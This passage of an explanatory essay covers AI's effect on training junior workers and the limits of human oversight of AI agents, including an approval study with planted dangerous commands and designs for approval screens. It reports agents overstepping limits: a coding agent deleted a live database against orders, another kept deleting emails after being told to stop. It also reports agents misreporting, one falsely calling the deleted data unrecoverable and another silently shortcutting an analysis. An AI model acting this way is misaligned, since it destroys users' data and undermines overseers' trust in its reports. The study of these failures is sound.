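The gain shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, so falling below *e* doesn't immediately end apprenticeships. If AI also raised the fully trained person's output from 100 to 300, even a floor of 80 would leave the old schedule intact. Rayo suggested to Kellogg Insight that universities could bring graduates above the floor before anyone hires them, especially by teaching general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output.

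Garicano and Rayo's model follows one senior and one trainee. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) looks at the whole economy and raises the less obvious worry that every novice might still find a job but learn from a worse mentor. It focuses on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't fully put into words and so learn by working beside someone who has it.

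In the model, there are as many novices as experts, and each novice acquires the skill of the expert she works for. Novices would accept low pay to work for the best experts, but wages can't go below zero, and novices can't borrow against skills they don't yet have. If each project needs four novices, the top quarter of experts employ them all. If machines take over half the novices' tasks, each of those experts needs only two, and the other novices go to the next quarter. Everyone is still employed, and output rises at once because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are running projects. But half the novices now learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills, so growth slows.

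The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts so much time that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but has only anecdotes about where displaced graduates end up. Ide has better evidence that working near experienced colleagues matters, citing research at a large company where young engineers who sat near senior ones received more feedback and later wrote better code.

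### Trainee surgeons and robots

Matt Beane studied what happens when experts stop needing their trainees' help. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he observed traditional and robotic surgery at five sites over two years, and interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee holds back tissue, then closes wounds, then does more of the operation as the surgeon comes to trust her. In robotic surgery, one surgeon can control all of the robot's arms from a console, so the trainees Beane observed had far less to do.

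Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did it by learning in ways that their profession did not approve. They specialised in robotics early and so got less general training. They rehearsed on simulators and studied videos when their profession preferred practice on real operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required. Beane concluded that this produced too few surgeons, and that their skills were too narrow.

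The study describes how trainees learned but doesn't show whether patients did worse. It is still good evidence for the models' starting assumption that trainees get to practise because someone needs their work. The trainees kept their posts, so counting training places would not have revealed the problem. Beane (2024), in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, sees similar disruption in other professions but thinks people can still preserve apprenticeship.

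### Junior and senior software engineers

Junior software engineers can use an agent themselves, which gives them a source of help that the surgical trainees lacked. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, studied 20 engineers in three phases:

| Phase | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five senior engineers | Broke down tasks from their own work, identified where judgment mattered, and rated which task best showed tacit knowledge |
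| 2 | Ten juniors with no more than a year's full-time experience | Spent up to 30 minutes fixing an unfamiliar web application with the coding agent Cursor |
| 3 | Five other senior engineers | Each reviewed the code, prompts and written summaries of two anonymous juniors |

The application had three bugs and showed no error messages. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. Half rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5. The juniors' average confidence that they could code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 during the session.

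On familiar work, seniors and juniors both kept control by giving the agent small, well-defined tasks. They differed more on unfamiliar work. Seniors said they used AI for ideas or small pieces of code and did the design themselves. Some juniors handed over almost everything, while others distrusted the agent so much that they barely used it. The junior who fixed nothing had mostly asked it conceptual questions, and thought afterwards that relying on it more would have helped.

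Several juniors felt uneasy about what they produced. One said of AI-written code, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works." A senior complained that juniors now report that something is broken without suggesting why. Juniors also turned to AI first for mentoring, partly because their seniors were busy, but still asked people why a team had made a decision. Many engineers had limited say in whether to use AI. Sixteen of the 20 said their companies encouraged it, and some employers required it.

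Feng and colleagues observed the juniors at work but relied on the seniors' own accounts of how they use AI. No senior attempted the debugging task, so part of the contrast may come from comparing what juniors did with what seniors said they do. The study also had no juniors working without AI, who might have been just as lost in unfamiliar code. It is more useful for explaining how juniors lose track of their work than for showing that AI is the cause. All the seniors had learned before these tools existed, and several said they still relied on instincts they had developed by breaking things and repairing them by hand.

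### The fall in junior hiring

Other young people may not get entry-level jobs at all. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

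Most of the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to support their own work. Young workers also did worse in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. Both results are what one would expect if AI were taking over the routine work that juniors do in exchange for training. Base pay has hardly responded, so the data don't yet show the pay changes that Autor and Thompson's model would predict.

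Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging somewhat around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Rising interest rates are another possible cause, because they made companies cautious about hiring just as ChatGPT appeared. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and excluding technology companies and computer jobs doesn't eliminate it.

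Government records show a similar fall. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that early-career employment in the most exposed industries dropped by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. But hiring fell immediately, before many companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT. Some may have held back on hiring in anticipation, but other causes probably contributed to the early drop.

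Other researchers doubt that AI has had much effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 was no higher in the summer of 2026 than in previous summers, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching. Summer is when new graduates look for work, and AI use was more widespread than ever. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also concludes that AI exposure doesn't appear to be behind the weak job market for young graduates. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports on a Danish study of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, which found that adopting AI had no effect on their earnings or hours. However, that study surveyed people who had jobs, so it is less informative about people who weren't hired.

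The number of junior jobs in exposed occupations can fall while graduate unemployment holds steady, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer may take another job or stay out of the workforce, and neither counts as unemployment. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, from the Dallas Fed, traces the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, with layoffs playing little part. None of these figures would show the problem Ide describes, in which graduates find jobs but work for weaker mentors. To detect it, researchers would have to track whom graduates work for and how good the graduates are at their jobs several years later.

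Employers could also change what juniors do. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call-centre career in which workers start by answering customers, then handle difficult cases, evaluate quality, design AI conversations and finally supervise operations. Along the way, juniors would practise on the AI's output instead of routine calls. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) suggests judging junior engineers by how well they recognise their own errors and gaps in knowledge when they use AI. Both ideas depend on beginners learning to check work they have never done themselves, but in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors in code.

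## How much control a person in the loop has

Finding errors is much of what companies expect from a person in the loop. As Passi and Singh recount, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode told users "you're always in control", since they could interrupt the agent or take over at any point. The case for this kind of oversight, which means watching, checking, stopping and correcting an automated system, has three premises and a conclusion:

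1. A person is in a position to intervene.
2. She can notice when the system makes an error.
3. She can act before the error does its harm.
4. So she controls the outcome.

An Approve or Stop button makes only the first premise true. Suppose the button always works, but the person using it notices three in ten errors and stops half of those in time. She then prevents 15% of the errors.

The third premise often seems to hold for office software, because a person can pause an agent halfway through a spreadsheet and come back later, which nobody can do with an aircraft. But some steps do their damage in under a second. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored.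 Lemkin recovered because the data could still be restored and he didn't rely on the agent's report.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The classic argument against the second and third premises comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

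Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new temperature with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. She may not even be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own clumsy correction.

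The person in the loop also has to work out what is wrong, and people keep the knowledge this takes by using it. Former manual operators were running the automated plants of the early 1980s, and Bainbridge reported concern that the next generation would lack that experience.

Even a well-practised operator needs time to catch up. In manual plants, operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Something unusual has probably happened, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

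Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge concludes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments on people looking out for rare signals that nobody can pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. She calls it "impossible", which is a little strong, since Mackworth's watchers missed more signals as time passed but still caught some. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

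Bainbridge points out that the computer has the job because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors. The operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, so she can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator's judgment is a poor test of the computer's decisions.

Some of these steps apply to AI agents better than others. Taking over a database requires no manual dexterity, and most office work can wait while a person catches up. Evidence that people lose skills by using AI is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The problems of watching and of catching up are almost the same with AI agents. The last step applies only to some tasks, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a traveller who couldn't have found the cheapest route to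 Osaka can still see that the agent has booked the wrong day.

### Situation awareness, complacency and automation bias

When Bainbridge's operators took over, they lacked what is now called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defines it as having three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An agent's log mostly helps with the first. A shop owner whose agent is deleting customer records might see a delete command in the log without understanding that it also affects those customers' orders, or she might understand that but not foresee that next month's sales report will be wrong.

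People who have been supervising automation are slower to notice that it has failed and worse at taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley attributes it to lapses in attention, changes in feedback, and the switch from actively working things out to passively receiving information. In one experiment, people made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice by following rules. When it failed, those with less situation awareness took longer to decide.

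Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which operators become less aware of the situation, and less likely to be able to take over, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Slides published by NASA describe this as a trade-off, with more automation bringing greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. According to the slides, showing people more of what the system is doing can reduce the problems.

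This can still be worthwhile. If a better agent makes a tenth as many errors and its user catches half as large a share of them, fewer errors get through. But the user contributes less to that result than before and may be unprepared for the errors that remain.

AI has made the operator's job harder in at least one respect. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists among its new ironies that people struggle to understand AI and adapt to it, and that its limitations are hard to see. An operator who had twenty years to learn how a particular valve controller tended to fail may have only a month with an agent before its provider replaces the model. The NRC's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a presentation on the US nuclear regulator's website, adds that AI can bias what its users pay attention to and decide. If it does, the person and the AI will tend to make the same mistakes.

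Two habits make errors harder to notice, even for someone who knows the work. Complacency is checking a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't eliminate it. People who use an agent so they can do something else normally have competing tasks.

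The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995 with several people in the loop. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. For more than a day, the autopilot steered by an estimate based on speed and heading that didn't account for wind and current. The officers checked the position regularly, but they relied on the same display that was feeding the autopilot and overlooked the small code on it that showed the satellite signal was gone. Near the coast, one of them saw a buoy on the radar at about the time he expected one and took it for the right buoy. By then the ship was 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, along with their training and the design of the bridge equipment.

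### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh break down what the officers would have needed into four conditions. The first three make the fourth worth having, since a Stop button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The shop owner and the fruit-fly researchers whom Passi and Singh observed are at opposite ends:

| Condition | What it requires | Shop owner at a confirmation box | Researchers reviewing the fly analysis |
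|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Little | Good, since evaluating agents was their project |
| Observation | Seeing the agent's steps and being able to interpret them | A count of records, and perhaps SQL she can't read | Saved records of the steps, which they could read |
| Control | Directing the work and limiting what the agent may do | Her request and the product's settings | They wrote the task and the instructions |
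| Intervention | Stopping, correcting or undoing the work in time | She can refuse, or restore a backup if there is one | They could reject the result and run the task again |

Even the researchers first counted the analysis as a success, because the averages were close enough. They discovered only when they went through the steps that the agent had used one fly to stand in for the whole group.

An invented example shows how lucky the agent was. Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres a second. The average is 10, so an agent that uses only the middle fly gets exactly the right answer, but one that uses the fastest fly gets an answer 20% too high. A test that allows a 5% error would pass one choice of fly in five without checking the method. The shortcut also discards the evidence of whether the other flies responded to the light in the same way, which is what a biologist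 most needs to know to trust the result.

Anyone who checks only the answer will miss errors of this kind. The researchers caught this one because they knew the accepted method, had the records, and didn't have to decide while the agent was running. We can't tell from a single case how often agents take such shortcuts, but an office that checks only final figures couldn't find out.

Another task in the same laboratory was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. To check the labels, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly is walking. If they didn't, he could see in seconds that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

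But the plot can look fine even when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label ends up one video frame off. The code still runs without errors, and the legs in the plot still alternate. An expert who glances at a well-chosen plot can therefore quickly catch a large error but miss a small one that affects every data point.

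Reading everything isn't a realistic alternative. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the 7,230-word log that five agents left when they named two cities. According to Passi and Singh, people often can't tell from such records why an agent chose a tool, dropped a constraint or accepted another agent's answer. Asking an agent to explain itself may not help, because its account of its own steps can be incomplete or false.

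Checking everything can also cancel the benefit of help. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

Passi and Singh say the companies whose agents they observed provide plenty of ways to intervene and some ways to control an agent, but much less support for knowledge and observation. They think one reason is that a confirmation box is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their fieldwork was in scientific research, where people expect to defend their methods, so workers in other fields may have even less information about what their agents do.

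### The approval study

Confirmation boxes at least allow a direct test of the second premise, because researchers can put something dangerous in one and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one such test. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment, approving or refusing its actions. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if they did.

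Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
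| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If the failures had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands instead of six. Perhaps those commands were harder to recognise as dangerous. Whatever the reason, a person behind an automated check is a weaker backup than the two separate success rates suggest.

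Testers did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Bainbridge and the research on complacency would predict this, but the article doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked fastest.

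With this many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. Whether the figure applies to ordinary users is less certain. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing if a command destroyed something, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. A shop owner would probably check a command that deletes her own records more carefully, though she is less able than a professional to understand it. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

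Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it published the study to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check would have stopped in the same experiment. The comparison is incomplete without that number, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, 13.6% doesn't look like effective oversight. Even if people stopped four times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would approve nearly half of them.

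The same pattern appears in ordinary use of Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably safe. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous. Reading a thousand prompts for 15 seconds each would take more than four hours and turn up one bad command, while someone who approved them all unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Approving prompts unread is therefore a reasonable habit for a busy person, except that it lets the dangerous command through.

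Many users have set up their tools to skip permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans are written in ordinary language, come up less often, and raise questions that users have opinions about, such as which feature to build first. But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, so the 39% rate doesn't measure how many harmful plans they would catch. Nobody has reported a version of the experiment with the 1,053 testers that hid the dangerous item in a plan.

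On 14 August, a week after publishing the study, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default on those plans the next week. People who had saved a different setting kept it. The new default moved everyone else from approving each action to usually approving none. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

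### Whether weak oversight does harm

A person who catches one dangerous command in seven is better than nobody, if her presence changes nothing else. One group of critics thinks it also changes the person herself, and another thinks it changes the decisions of the institutions around her.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that reliable oversight requires attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work, and that long use of AI erodes all three. Experienced programmers who supervise agents start to take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

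Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check the next round even less carefully. The loop resembles the way chatbot users can give high ratings to flattering answers. It is a plausible hypothesis, but the paper doesn't trace it in any deployed agent.

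They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts, so its user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. However, the experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's earlier data approved fewer actions one by one and interrupted more often, which could be a sensible adaptation.

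The slogan also covers two different processes, loss of attention and loss of the knowledge needed to judge the work. Attention can fall within an hour and recover after a break, and the approval study supports this reasonably well. Losing knowledge would take much longer and be harder to reverse, and the evidence for it is weaker. Overseeing isn't necessarily the cause of that loss. An accountant who forgets how to do a routine task forgets because software has been doing it, whether or not she was checking the software.

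Mitchell and colleagues also reply to an objection about better tools. They agree that clearer logs and explanations help, but say that people seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. These problems limit the hope, raised in NASA's slides, that transparency could reduce the harm from failures without reducing the benefits. A third objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can fix the problem, since users may prefer answers that make them less sceptical.

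In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used in government decisions, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, in Green's view, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The agency and the company that sold the software can then avoid responsibility for its faults.

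The second part follows from the first only if agencies would have rejected or repaired some of these systems had they been unable to rely on a human check. That is hard to prove, since an agency under pressure to save money might have bought the software anyway. A human official can also be worth having for more than catching errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may need a person who will listen to her and can reverse the decision.

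Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that people can really oversee it in the proposed way. The public would then review the agency's case. Anthropic's study is close to the evidence Green asks for, but it came after people had relied on permission prompts for more than a year. When the company tested the prompts at scale, it found that most of the reassurance they had offered was unfounded. Governments have meanwhile begun to write human oversight into law, including in the European Union's AI Act, which makes Green's first point more important.

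### Supervising plans instead of actions

Defenders of human oversight can accept the approval study's results and argue that it tested people on the wrong job. They can say that machines should check single actions, because they don't get tired, while people supervise goals and plans, where their own wishes matter. The difference between 39% and 3% gives this view some support. So does the last step of Bainbridge's argument, where she says the only monitoring an operator could still attempt is judging whether the computer's decisions are acceptable overall.

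The proposal would relieve people of the task they do worst, but approving a good plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Someone could have fully understood and approved the accepted method for the fly analysis, and the agent could still have used only one fly. No command in that analysis destroyed anything or sent data anywhere, so it contained nothing for a check for dangerous actions to block.

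Three errors illustrate what each kind of check can catch:

| Error | Person approving the plan | Automated check on actions | Person reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent treats customers as old after one year, and the owner meant three | Likely to catch it if the plan states the period | Unlikely, since the command fits the plan | Might notice that too many customers are gone |
| A command to delete customers also deletes their orders | Only if the plan mentions the orders | Likely | Yes, but possibly too late |
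| One fly stands in for the whole group | No | No | Only by reading the steps |

Leaving the actions to the machine may also make it harder to take over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested different ways of dividing a control task between people and a computer. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the task themselves. The experiment used a fast-moving task and a machine simpler than an AI agent, so it may overstate the difficulty for someone who can pause an agent and read for an hour. But it suggests that a person who only approves plans will be less ready to step in when a plan goes wrong halfway through.

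### When another AI does the checking

The shop owner on the new default still decides what to ask for, and she can switch back to approving every action. If she knows which rules she needs, she can also tell the agent what it must never do, such as delete anything from the orders table. She then decides once in advance instead of case by case. Because the rule applies to every command, it may give her more control than a prompt she would have clicked through.

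Anthropic decides most of the rest. It checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. These criteria are sensible, but they reflect the provider's idea of danger and could miss a mistake such as marking the wrong 300 customers as inactive, which is reversible and stays within the shop's database. An AI check could compare that action with the owner's request, but if she asked only to "remove inactive customers", it would have very little to compare it with.

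She also can't easily tell how well the check is working. If it lets a harmful action through, the session looks the same to her as one with nothing to block. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm applies here, and adding a third AI to check the second would only raise the same question about the third. Someone with enough resources could plant known errors and count how many get through, as Anthropic did with its testers. A shop owner is unlikely to do that, so she has to rely on the provider's tests or on someone independent who repeats them.

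Claude Code goes back to asking her for manual approval after a check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. By then the agent may have been working for hours while she served customers. She has to work out what it was trying to do and why the check kept blocking it, then decide whether the next command is safe. She can also end the interruption without doing any of this, by clicking Approve.

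## Interface and workplace designs meant to keep people in control

If the shop owner clicks Approve without knowing what she is approving, the screen may be partly to blame, since it shows her one command and two buttons. Designers have proposed better screens, and also ways to organise work so that people keep the knowledge they need to use them. The evidence behind these ideas varies a great deal:

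| Design | What it is meant to protect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Control of means | One experiment, in which user-written rules did worse |
| Joint planning | Choice of ends, control of means | One experiment with mixed results |
| Approval screens that show consequences | Understanding | One promising experiment |
| Selected cues and linked records | Understanding | Three very small studies |
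| Placed pauses | Control of means | One experiment, which found a saving in time |
| Structured handover | Understanding | Hospital studies; for agents, mostly proposals |
| Undo | Control after the fact | Technical tests without users |
| Committing to an answer first | Independent judgment | Several experiments with mixed results |
| Unaided practice and rotation | Ability to act without AI | Long use in aviation, little direct testing |
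| Hints instead of answers | Ability to act without AI | Trials with students |

### Limits on what an agent may touch

The shop owner's agent can't delete anything from the orders table if it lacks permission to, however it interprets her request. Telling it not to delete orders is a weaker safeguard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

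Yan tested whether people outside the software industry protect themselves better by writing their own rules. In a simulation, 113 participants supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

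The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, while the group that decided on every action approved 40%. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected already. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, and because it counts any unrequested action as a failure, including a call to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone was happy to approve. All three groups felt about equally in control.

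The few "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without requiring anyone's attention. But the rules are inflexible, since someone who forbids all deletions also blocks the ones she wants. Software also has to recognise which tools a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### Planning the job together

Some agents let the user edit a plan before acting on it, so she can correct a misunderstanding before it does damage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent at each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

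Editing helped when the plan was flawed. In one task, the agent had put two actions into a single step and always missed one. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But people also made good plans worse. Three plans with perfect scores on a five-point scale averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In one of those tasks, the success rate was 89% to 95% without editing and 75% to 82% with it. Editing also made the work more demanding and frustrating, and it didn't help people tell which plans to trust.

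Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, so they are clearly more engaged with plans, but these results suggest that their changes may not improve the plans. Agents have also become better at planning since this study, so users have fewer mistakes to fix but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

In another task, the plan was fine, but the agent kept choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could correct the agent during the work, success rose from about 5% to about 22%.

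Users also have to decide how much to specify in a prompt. The biology team that Passi and Singh observed compared a sparse prompt with one that supplied the intermediate steps and file conventions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but cost more to run. Writing the detailed prompt also requires the scientist to do much of the thinking herself.

### Approval screens that show consequences

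An action can look harmless when the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to her auditor. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice rows into that file.

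Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third, but put the user's original restriction at the top and combined the relevant steps into one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

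| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

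Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging that information better helped. After adjustment, the better arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the problem depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

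People would probably catch less in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. The summaries in the experiment were also correct, but in a real product, software has to find the connection between the file and the invoices. If it misses the connection, the user won't see it either.

### A few good cues, linked to the evidence

The fly researcher who checks an analysis by plotting two legs needs very little of the agent's log. He also likes to separate standing from stepping with a simple cut-off speed, because he can see it on a graph and judge whether it makes sense. Passi and Singh recommend that designers choose such cues to suit the field, the task and the person, with detailed records for an expert and alerts or simple summaries for a novice. They also want users to be able to click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Jang and Sundar (2026),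 in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that ChatGPT's agent mode shows so many steps that people may give up checking. They would let users choose which explanations they see and when. These are proposals rather than tested designs.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three related studies, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that displays its steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

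In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with citations, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and whether the agent had met them. The tasks weren't balanced across the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' comments suggest that flowcharts did badly because people thought the steps were reasonable and didn't check whether the agent had carried them out properly.

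For the third study, a controlled experiment, the researchers built a screen that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants used both this screen and the ordinary one, and half the answers on each were wrong. With the new screen, they took less time to correctly identify an error (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their overall accuracy hardly changed (0.18). They were also considerably more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (0.85). These estimates are rough because the experiment had only 12 participants, all of them employees of a large technology firm.

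The ticks on the screen may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a green tick appeared even when the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement. A link to the evidence is useful only if people follow it, and they are more likely to when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. The leg plot meets that condition because the researcher can read it in seconds.

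### Pauses and handovers

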